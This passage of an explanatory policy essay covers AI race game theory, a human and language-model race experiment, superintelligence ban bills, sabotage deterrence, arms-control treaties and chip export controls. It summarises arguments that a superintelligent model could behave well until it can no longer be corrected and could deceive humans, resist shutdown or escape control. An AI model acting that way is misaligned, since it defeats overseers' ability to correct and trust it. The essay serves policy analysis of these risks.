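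For s = 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, teams skip precautions and are better off doing so. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that safe development spreads on its own. Between 0.33 and 0.78, the teams face a dilemma because unsafe development spreads even though they would be better off developing safely. The paper argues that only this middle range calls for regulation.

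Reducing s, the speed advantage of cutting corners, widens the range in which the dilemma occurs, which has width 2/(3s). When s is barely above 1, the range runs from almost zero to about 0.67, because even a tiny speed advantage wins the whole prize.

Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help either, though this strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games. Against an unsafe rival, a team using it falls half a step behind in the first round, then moves at the rival's speed and never catches up.

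### Penalties

In this model, the teams themselves penalize and reward each other. A safe team can slow down a rival that skipped precautions, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but doing so also slows the safe team somewhat.

If a penalty is harsh enough to stop both teams, the unsafe team no longer collects 60 from a safe rival. Its total falls from 90 to 30, so the safe team comes out ahead with the same 50 as before. The penalty favors safety throughout the dilemma range, even though it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. In most games of this kind, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher much less than the offender.

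A milder penalty works in part of the dilemma range. If both teams lose one unit of speed, the punisher stops and the unsafe team continues at 0.5. The unsafe team still wins, but it needs about 200 rounds instead of 67, which reduces the prize to about 20 per round. The totals are then roughly equal at 50 each. Penalties that slow the race more let punishers prevail in more of the dilemma range.

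Penalties become a problem when they slow the punisher a little and the offender a lot. Suppose a penalty cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the offender's from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher then finishes first and takes the whole prize, worth about 70 a round, and safety wins by 120 to 30. But punishers would also win if the risk of disaster were only 10%, by 120 to about 68. At that level of risk, two unsafe teams would earn about 68 each and two safe teams only 50, so the penalty has made the teams worse off. The paper calls this over-regulation. It happens because punishers win by finishing first, regardless of how dangerous the skipped precaution was.

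The label "over-regulation" depends on counting only what the teams earn. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by the equivalent of 100 a round, safety would be better overall once the risk passed 0.14, instead of 0.33, while the teams' own incentives would stay the same. Some of what the paper counts as over-regulation would then be worth having.

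### Rewards

A safe team can also speed up a safe partner, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Suppose a reward adds 3 to the partner's speed and slows the giver by 1.5. Two teams that reward each other both move at 2.5 and earn 125 a round. They still get nothing against an unsafe rival, but their total of 125 is more than the unsafe side's 90. With these numbers, safe teams come out ahead only if the exchange gives each a net gain of more than 0.8 in speed.

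Rewards also attract free riders. A team can take precautions and accept a reward without giving one in return. It then moves at a speed of 4 while the team that rewarded it goes backwards, so the free rider wins the prize. Free riders displace the teams that give rewards, and unsafe teams then displace the free riders because hardly any teams are left to reward safety. In the simulations, teams that give rewards stay rare, although their presence helps other safe teams recover.

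Penalties reduce unsafe development at least as well as rewards in most of the dilemma range. The exception is a reward that costs a lot but returns much more, like the one above. In the paper's model, punishers prevail when they share a population with rewarders, because they accept rewards without giving any.

Rewards work better when risk is low because they don't discourage beneficial risk-taking. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This rule makes sense if too much regulation is about as bad as too little. But someone who thinks an AI disaster could be irreversible would accept a good deal of over-regulation to avoid it, and would not wait for proof of high risk before using penalties.

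Unlike the teams in the model, a government isn't racing, so it loses no speed by helping one of them. Suppose it gives every safe team an extra 0.4 in speed, through a research grant for example. Safe teams then move at 1.4, still lose to unsafe rivals at 1.5, and lose the overall comparison by 70 to 90. If the grant adds 0.6 instead, they win every race against an unsafe rival and the overall comparison by 240 to 30. In this model, a grant therefore does little unless it covers the whole speed gap. This favours McGinnis's idea of paying for progress and safeguards together, but only if the government can afford a grant that large.

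### Promises to develop safely

Penalising every team that skips precautions causes over-regulation. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, limit the penalty to teams that break an agreement to develop safely. Two teams can make this agreement before the race, but it holds only if both accept it. A team that refuses can skip precautions without penalty.

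A voluntary promise works in the model because committed teams also skip precautions when a rival refuses to commit, so the rival no longer gets an easy win. With the earlier numbers, a committed team earns 50 against another committed team and 30 against one that refused. A team that refuses earns 30 against either kind. Added across the two kinds of rival, committing earns 80 and refusing earns 60.

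If the risk of disaster is only 10%, refusing an agreement scores 135, compared with about 118 for accepting one, and refusing is also better for the teams as a group. If we ignore the small deduction for making an agreement, accepting starts to score higher when the risk reaches exactly 1 − 1/s, which is also where safety becomes better for the group.

| Incentive | Safe v. unsafe total, 60% risk | Safe v. unsafe total, 10% risk |
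|---|---|---|
| None | 50 v. 90 | 50 v. 203 |
| Penalty that stops both teams | 50 v. 30 | 50 v. 68 |
| Cheap, effective penalty | 120 v. 30 | 120 v. 68 |
| Reward of 3 at a cost of 1.5 | 125 v. 90 | 125 v. 203 |
| Promise by both teams | 80 v. 60 | 118 v. 135 |

These totals leave out teams that promise to be safe and then cheat. Han and colleagues include them and find that some survive when penalties are inefficient. Commitments therefore still need enforcement, by the other team or an outside institution, and someone must be able to detect cheating. The scheme also relies on the threat that if one major developer refused to sign, the others would drop their own precautions, which would be alarming in practice.

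### Weak rules for one company in the chain

In the race model, each developer is a single team that controls the whole system. In practice, one company often builds a general model and another adapts it for a hospital or a bank, so a regulator has to decide which of them to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for the second company alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

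In the simplest version of the model, safety is a number, and customers pay more for a safer product. The general developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, and the two share the revenue. If they split it equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total safety of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

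Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 the two companies were already achieving. The general developer can stop investing, because the specialist must meet the standard anyway. The specialist then makes all the investment and barely breaks even, while the general developer's profit rises to 0.245 and safety falls to 0.49. In the paper's version of this example, the companies bargain over how to share the revenue after they learn of the rule, and safety still falls.

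A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but a weaker standard can reduce safety by more. With the equal split, the general developer gains by withdrawing once the standard passes 0.375, so a standard of 0.38 would cut safety from 0.5 to 0.38, almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 would change nothing, and one above 0.5 could not make the product less safe unless the companies abandoned it.

Laufer and colleagues also show that rules for both companies can help everyone. If the general developer must bring the product's safety to 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal agreement would not achieve this, because once the general developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the general developer worse off than with no agreement. The rule makes the specialist's promise believable,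 much as the threat of a penalty does for teams that commit to safety in the race.

This weakens the case for regulating only the use of AI, which Koonin considers more feasible than regulating its development. A strict rule on use can still raise safety in the model, so the danger comes from rules that require slightly less than companies already do. Legislators may be drawn to such rules because companies don't resist them.

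The model cannot show how often this happens. It assumes that companies always obey, and the simple version also assumes that extra safety always raises revenue. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law or determine whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### How people played the race

People may not behave as the race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 online participants from 172 pairs. Han also co-wrote the race model and the paper on commitments.

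Each participant played a company. Safe development moved it forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 more per round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so races averaged nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. However, it could lose all its earnings in a setback, which was more likely the larger the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

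The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. They expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later.

The first failure is striking because the expected payoff from unsafe play differed so much between the two risk levels. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 27 each with a maximum risk of 60%, and only 7 with a maximum of 90%. An evolutionary version of the game, in which strategies spread by imitation, predicts at its main setting that unsafe play falls from 98% to about 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Fernández Domingos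 and Han could fit the model to the results only by adding much more random behaviour, so the fit is weak support for the theory.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. When a player had just played safe and the race was level, their odds of playing unsafe in the next round were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. People who played unsafe in the first round also did so more often later.

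The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of an unsafe choice. The game's rules could also explain unsafe play more simply than fear of losing does. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could play unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 a round at no risk.

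These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not assign opponents' moves at random. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

If people tend to match an unsafe rival, one developer's decision to cut corners could spread, and stopping the first offender would prevent more harm than that offender would cause alone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments as ways to interrupt this pattern. Their experiment gives some reason to doubt that transparency would be enough. Participants could see their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk in every round, but still played unsafe more than half the time in the early rounds.

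### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
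| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73–83% |

Even a model with an average close to the human one did not play like the human participants as a group. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The best predictor of unsafe play was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

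In races with three to five players, a model's reaction to falling behind could depend on a sentence in its instructions. When the instructions didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place. When the instructions described an executive who was very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%).

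A low rate of unsafe choices is weak evidence that a model is cautious, because the model may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model far from today's frontier. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the models in the table, so it is unknown how well those models understood the race. The rates of unsafe choices are a poor guide to how AI agents would behave if a company let them make real decisions about safety.

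### Assumptions about the prize and the players

The race model gives the whole prize to the winner. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that real AI markets can support several systems at once, such as open and proprietary models, and that laboratories sometimes cooperate on safety tests. They also note that most race models leave out users, who may refuse to use a system they don't trust.

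The results depend heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. Suppose the team that finishes second receives a fifth of the prize when the race ends. With a 60% risk of disaster and no other incentive, a safe team now earns 30 against an unsafe rival instead of nothing, and the unsafe team's winnings fall from 60 to 48. Safety comes out slightly ahead, by 80 to 78. Governments might therefore reduce recklessness by limiting how much the leader can take, for example through competition law or an agreement to share exceptional profits, without rewarding or punishing any safety decision.

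The players in these models are at worst reckless, and none of them wants the disaster. An unsafe team in the race loses everything if disaster strikes, and so does a winning participant in the experiment. The companies in the model by Laufer and colleagues lose revenue when their product is less safe.

In the race model, safe development spreads without intervention once the risk of disaster passes 0.78. But a developer who wanted a catastrophe would be more inclined to skip precautions as that risk rose. Such a developer could also easily refuse to make a voluntary promise, or make one dishonestly.

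A penalty could still work, because penalties in the race model slow a team down whatever its motives. In practice, that would mean taking away computing power, staff or access to other companies' models, which is closer to prevention than to changing someone's mind. Somebody would also have to detect the offence. Teams in the model always know whether their rival took precautions in the last round, but a malicious developer has strong reasons to hide what it is doing.

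In both the race model and the experiment, only a team that wins or ties can suffer a disaster, so a losing team is harmless. But a malicious developer could still cause harm after losing the race.

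## Proposals to ban superintelligence by law and treaty

People who want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, fear that it would kill everyone, whereas a disaster in the race models ruins only one developer. They expect this to happen even if developers are careful and have good intentions, so their proposals restrict what a system can do, regardless of its intended use.

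### Why good intentions would not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI" that McGinnis borrowed, now thinks nobody is close to knowing how to make a superintelligence friendly.

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems. They adjust a model until its behaviour scores well, but they cannot tell from a good score which goals the model has acquired. If a weak model has acquired the wrong goals, it makes mistakes that people can notice and correct. A model much smarter than its overseers could behave well until they could no longer correct it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the model off. This reasoning does not depend on the builder's motives, so a conscientious laboratory would get the same result as a terrorist group using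 the same methods.

If this is right, incentives can do little. A government cannot reward companies for selling a safe superintelligence that none of them can make, and giving well-meaning developers a head start would only bring the disaster sooner. Containment would also fail, because the benign system meant to do the containing would itself have to be a superintelligence.

A ban on superintelligence also looks more practical than a ban on most other kinds of AI. Frontier training meets Sandberg's condition of large, visible infrastructure, and only a few companies can afford it. If those companies stopped, their followers would have less to copy. Even a ban that eventually failed would give researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligent systems.

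The claim about control is the weak point, and many AI researchers think it is too confident. But the case for a ban does not need certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the question of how governments should respond if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%, as some other experts believe. That would mean about 800 million expected deaths, which alone would justify a drastic response. But a lower probability also makes a ban harder to keep, because a government has no reason to cheat if it thinks superintelligence means certain death, but might if it sees a 90% chance of enormous power.

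### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most prominent American proposal on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's definition covers any system that outperforms people in most areas of mental work, or that can plan and carry out a scheme to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Neither part of the definition mentions the builder's purpose. An earlier announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as "machines humans cannot control".

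The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions another, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would prohibit developing, possessing or funding such a system, or deploying it even within the company that made it.

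A separate pause would apply to any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would stop work at a scale the industry reached years ago. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, the kind of licensing Koonin rejects.

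Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The penalties are sanctions in Cooter's sense, since no company could pay for permission to continue.

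American law cannot stop a laboratory in Shanghai, so the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists coordination with allies and export controls.

The bill Sanders and Casar introduced has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Casar has said the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better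 AI, and that this might attract Republicans. In Britain, the Member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence in September 2026, but it is a private member's bill and has little chance of passing without government support.

### Definitions that cover existing systems

Reason objects that the precursor rule would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. The rule covers a system that automates AI research however fast the research goes, but the meaning of "greatly accelerate" is open to argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly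 because AI was helping with the research. A court might or might not call that great acceleration.

The magazine also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless when they know of a serious risk and ignore it. If a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is illegal, engineers may not know which risk they are supposed to be aware of.

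Supporters can answer that the law should cover recklessness because they expect the disaster to come from people who meant well and went ahead despite the risk. On that view, a law limited to people who intended to build an uncontrollable machine would catch almost nobody. Supporters can also defend the broad list by arguing that a legislature that waits until a system clearly exceeds human abilities may act too late.

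That is a good reason to forbid some capabilities early, but a poor reason to treat all six traits alike. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair them, and a model that automates AI research could also automate research on controlling AI. The pause would at least end once there were rules, whereas the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, has no such end condition. Casar's narrower bill would avoid part of this problem, although the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it. A workable version would need a test, such as the share of a laboratory's research that a system can complete without human help. Companies could then design systems to stay just below the threshold, but that is a smaller problem than having a law nobody can apply.

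### A rogue state's incentives

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument about non-compliant actors in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book. They expect governments that understand the danger to join a ban willingly, because no leader wants to die. They think even a sceptical leader would probably not risk trying to build superintelligence if the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their own survival.

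The first part of this answer changes the race from the previous section, in which each of two developers had a strong reason to cut corners, whatever the other did. Suppose the developers are now countries, "safe" means staying below an agreed limit, and both countries lose 100 in a disaster, in addition to the builder's lost winnings. The risk of disaster is still 60% if either country exceeds the limit.

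| | Rival stays below the limit | Rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A country that stays below earns | 50 | −60 |
| A country that exceeds it earns | 0 | −30 |

A country no longer gains by exceeding the limit if its rival respects it, since it would earn 0 instead of 50. It still gains if the rival is going to exceed the limit anyway. Each country therefore wants to comply as long as it trusts the other to comply, and a treaty with inspections could provide that trust. But if the shared loss from a disaster were below about 17 instead of 100, each country would again gain by exceeding the limit even if the other complied.

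Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A president who believes that has the incentives of the earlier game, in which the winner takes the prize.

The second part of the answer concerns a leader who remains unconvinced. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of someone who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Suppose this leader values success at 100, no change at zero, and extinction at −1,000. Building superintelligence is then worth 45 on average. If the leader values being stopped and punished by other countries at −200, the attempt is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being stopped exceeds about 18%, so even quite poor detection can deter this leader.

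Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from incentives, writing that the concerned powers can "shift the incentive landscape" for a rogue state. They disagree with McGinnis and Koonin partly about how large the incentive should be and whether it should apply to a company's budget, through a research grant, or to a ruler's chances of staying in power, through the threat of an air strike.

Deterrence, like other incentives, works only on someone with something to lose. A dictator who expects to be overthrown within the year might value doing nothing at −300, which is worse than being caught, at −200. Someone who wanted human extinction would not be deterred, so the coalition would have to find and destroy the project.

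North Korea's nuclear program offers evidence both for and against the idea that a ban on superintelligence could work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win. This supports their claim that even hostile governments avoid suicide. But outside pressure failed to stop North Korea from building the weapons. It joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A bomb can be stored for decades without being used, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as someone built it, so a coalition would have to prevent anyone from building one.

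### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to seize a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

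The rivals would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already vulnerable to each other in this way, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide.

A treaty banning superintelligence requires governments to accept that it is too dangerous for anyone to build, while deterrence only requires each government to fear that a rival might lose control of its project or succeed and dominate everyone else. Even a government confident in its own engineers would therefore have a reason to sabotage another country's project. Deterrence also allows far more AI development than a ban, and the strategy encourages states to keep competing in chips and commercial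 AI as long as they don't bid for dominance.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, when nobody outside the project knows how close it is. Suppose spies think a project will reach superintelligence in 6 to 24 months. A government that wants to be sure of stopping it must act within 6 months, even though the project might have needed another 18. The less a state knows about a rival's progress, the earlier it has to strike. A state that expects to be struck has a reason to scatter or bury its computers, which makes its progress even harder for rivals to judge.

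Sabotage also only delays a project, since a damaged one can restart. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states spell out which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection. With these additions, deterrence begins to resemble a treaty enforced by military threats, and the two could support each other.

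### Setting a limit that others can check

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit on general-purpose AI systems. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program has high intelligence but little generality, and a self-driving car is autonomous in a narrow domain. He is most worried about systems that have all three properties to a high degree, because they could replace people and escape their control. His strictest rules would apply only to those systems, so developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the properties.

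Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and a system's running speed at 10^20 operations a second. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties liable for harm without proof of fault, while giving safer designs a safe harbour. These liability rules would steer developers well before they reached the caps.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and rely on tracking advanced chips to check compliance.

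The table converts these numbers into time on real hardware to make them easier to compare. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip achieves in training.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | Time with 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | 3 days | 10 months |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25 | 1 month | 8 years |
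| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | 8 years | 800 years |

Koonin considers AI development nearly impossible to verify, and gives the example of a modest model trained on rented computers. The figures in the table only partly support this view. Someone with 100 hidden chips could break the draft treaty's limit within a year, but breaking Aguirre's higher limit would take a project large enough to be hard to hide. A higher limit is therefore easier to police, but it is less safe if superintelligence could emerge from less computation than the limit allows.

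Better methods make this choice harder over time. Suppose researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 8 × 10^25 at the start, so a fixed limit would gradually stop working. The draft treaty restricts research for this reason. These restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

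A long ban also has to withstand repeated attempts to break it. If inspectors catch 80% of secret projects, the chance that they catch all of five is only about a third. At 95%, it rises to 77%. The low detection rate that deters a calculating leader is therefore far too low to stop leaders who try anyway. Supporters of a treaty have to hope that the threat of discovery keeps attempts rare.

### Two treaties and the states that cheated

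Niall Ferguson, who called for AI arms control in the 2026 companion to Koonin's paper, has long described relations between the United States and China as a second cold war. The first cold war produced treaties between governments that deeply distrusted each other, and two of those treaties show what can happen when a signatory cheats.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the treaty behind Joy's precedent, took effect in 1975. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

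The convention failed to reduce the danger from the Soviet programme. It may have made that programme more valuable, because the United States had already destroyed its own biological weapons. Elsewhere it probably helped by giving governments a rule to cite against anyone who wanted such weapons, although many of its members had never wanted them. Having fewer programmes reduced the risk of an accident or theft.

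The world survived the Soviet Union's violation because the Soviets never used their hidden weapons in a war. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single secret project of that size would be enough to kill everyone once it succeeded in building superintelligence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and kept watch outside one of its missile factories. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

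For almost three decades, until Russia's violation ended it, the treaty kept Europe free of missiles that could have reached its cities within minutes. This gave leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. Unlike the 1972 agreement, the treaty relied on inspections, which worked partly because missiles are easy to count. An AI treaty could copy this approach most closely by limiting data centres and chips. Some American politicians want to start with a more limited agreement. Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", without endorsing a ban.

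### The cost of pausing alone

The Sanders–Casar pause would start immediately, while agreements with other countries would come later, if at all. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international deal. By Raschka's count, a Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the frontier. The United States could easily lose its lead during a year-long pause, and the new department would probably need at least a year to hire staff and write its rules.

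Sanders replies that companies which admit they are losing control should not make their products more advanced. If superintelligence would kill its builder, a country that stops pursuing it loses nothing by letting a rival get closer to building it. But the rival could still build it and kill everyone, so a pause by one country removes only part of the danger. Also, if the danger is smaller than Sanders believes, that country will have given its rival an economic and military advantage.

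The pause would also delay useful systems. Casar says it would not apply to all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical models often need far less than 10^25 operations to train, so work on many of them could continue. Researchers who rely on general frontier models would be limited to existing ones, and might lose those too if the precursor ban covers them.

Congress could reduce the disadvantages of a pause by making it conditional on China accepting an equivalent limit and allowing inspectors to check it. The United States could then offer its pause in negotiations, leverage it would lose by pausing immediately. But China could block the American pause by refusing to negotiate, and development would continue in both countries while diplomats talked. Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years may prefer to pause immediately despite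 the disadvantages.

### War by mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban could require military force, or even war if a non-compliant country escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. It is a precedent for using force, but is less reassuring about verification, because Iran suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors within weeks. Bombing a data centre in Russia, China or the United States would also be far more dangerous, because those countries, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

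The attackers could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Such an error would be easier to make with AI, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look like one doing permitted work, and a government that has publicly drawn a red line may feel it has to act on doubtful evidence.

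Yudkowsky and Soares reply that countries should state in advance exactly when they would use force, so that nobody provokes an attack by miscalculation. That helps when a government misjudges its opponents' resolve, but not when the intelligence is false, because a country that has done nothing wrong has no violation to stop. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors worked until days before the invasion and had found no stockpiles, but the governments that wanted war did not wait for them to finish. This suggests that a better safeguard would be a treaty that requires inspectors to examine a suspected site before anyone attacks it, and treats a refusal to admit them as the violation.

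Governments would still have to weigh the remaining risk of war against the risk from AI. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed state has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Someone who thinks the AI project it would destroy is almost certain to kill everyone should support the strike if nothing milder would work. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should oppose it, unless they think extinction would be more than five times as bad as a nuclear war that left survivors.

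## United States export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's AI development by refusing to sell it advanced chips and the machines that make them. Unlike the 1987 missile treaty, which lasted only as long as both governments were willing to stay in it, this policy does not require China's agreement. No government has made a larger attempt to deny AI capability to an uncooperative state. Records from customs offices, prosecutors and smugglers' sales are enough to judge roughly how well the policy has worked.

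### Why chips are a chokepoint

Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. According to Epoch AI, it held 90% of China's market for AI computing power before the controls. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips using lithography machines, which print circuits with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of this memory. The United States claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology, so it can put pressure on every stage of production.

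China can make AI chips without these suppliers, but the chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. The best chip from Huawei, China's leading designer, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's.

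Memory is the main constraint. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of chips above a set performance level. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened them and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Nvidia complied by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. It sold almost $18 billion worth before the department restricted the H20 too in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction three months later.

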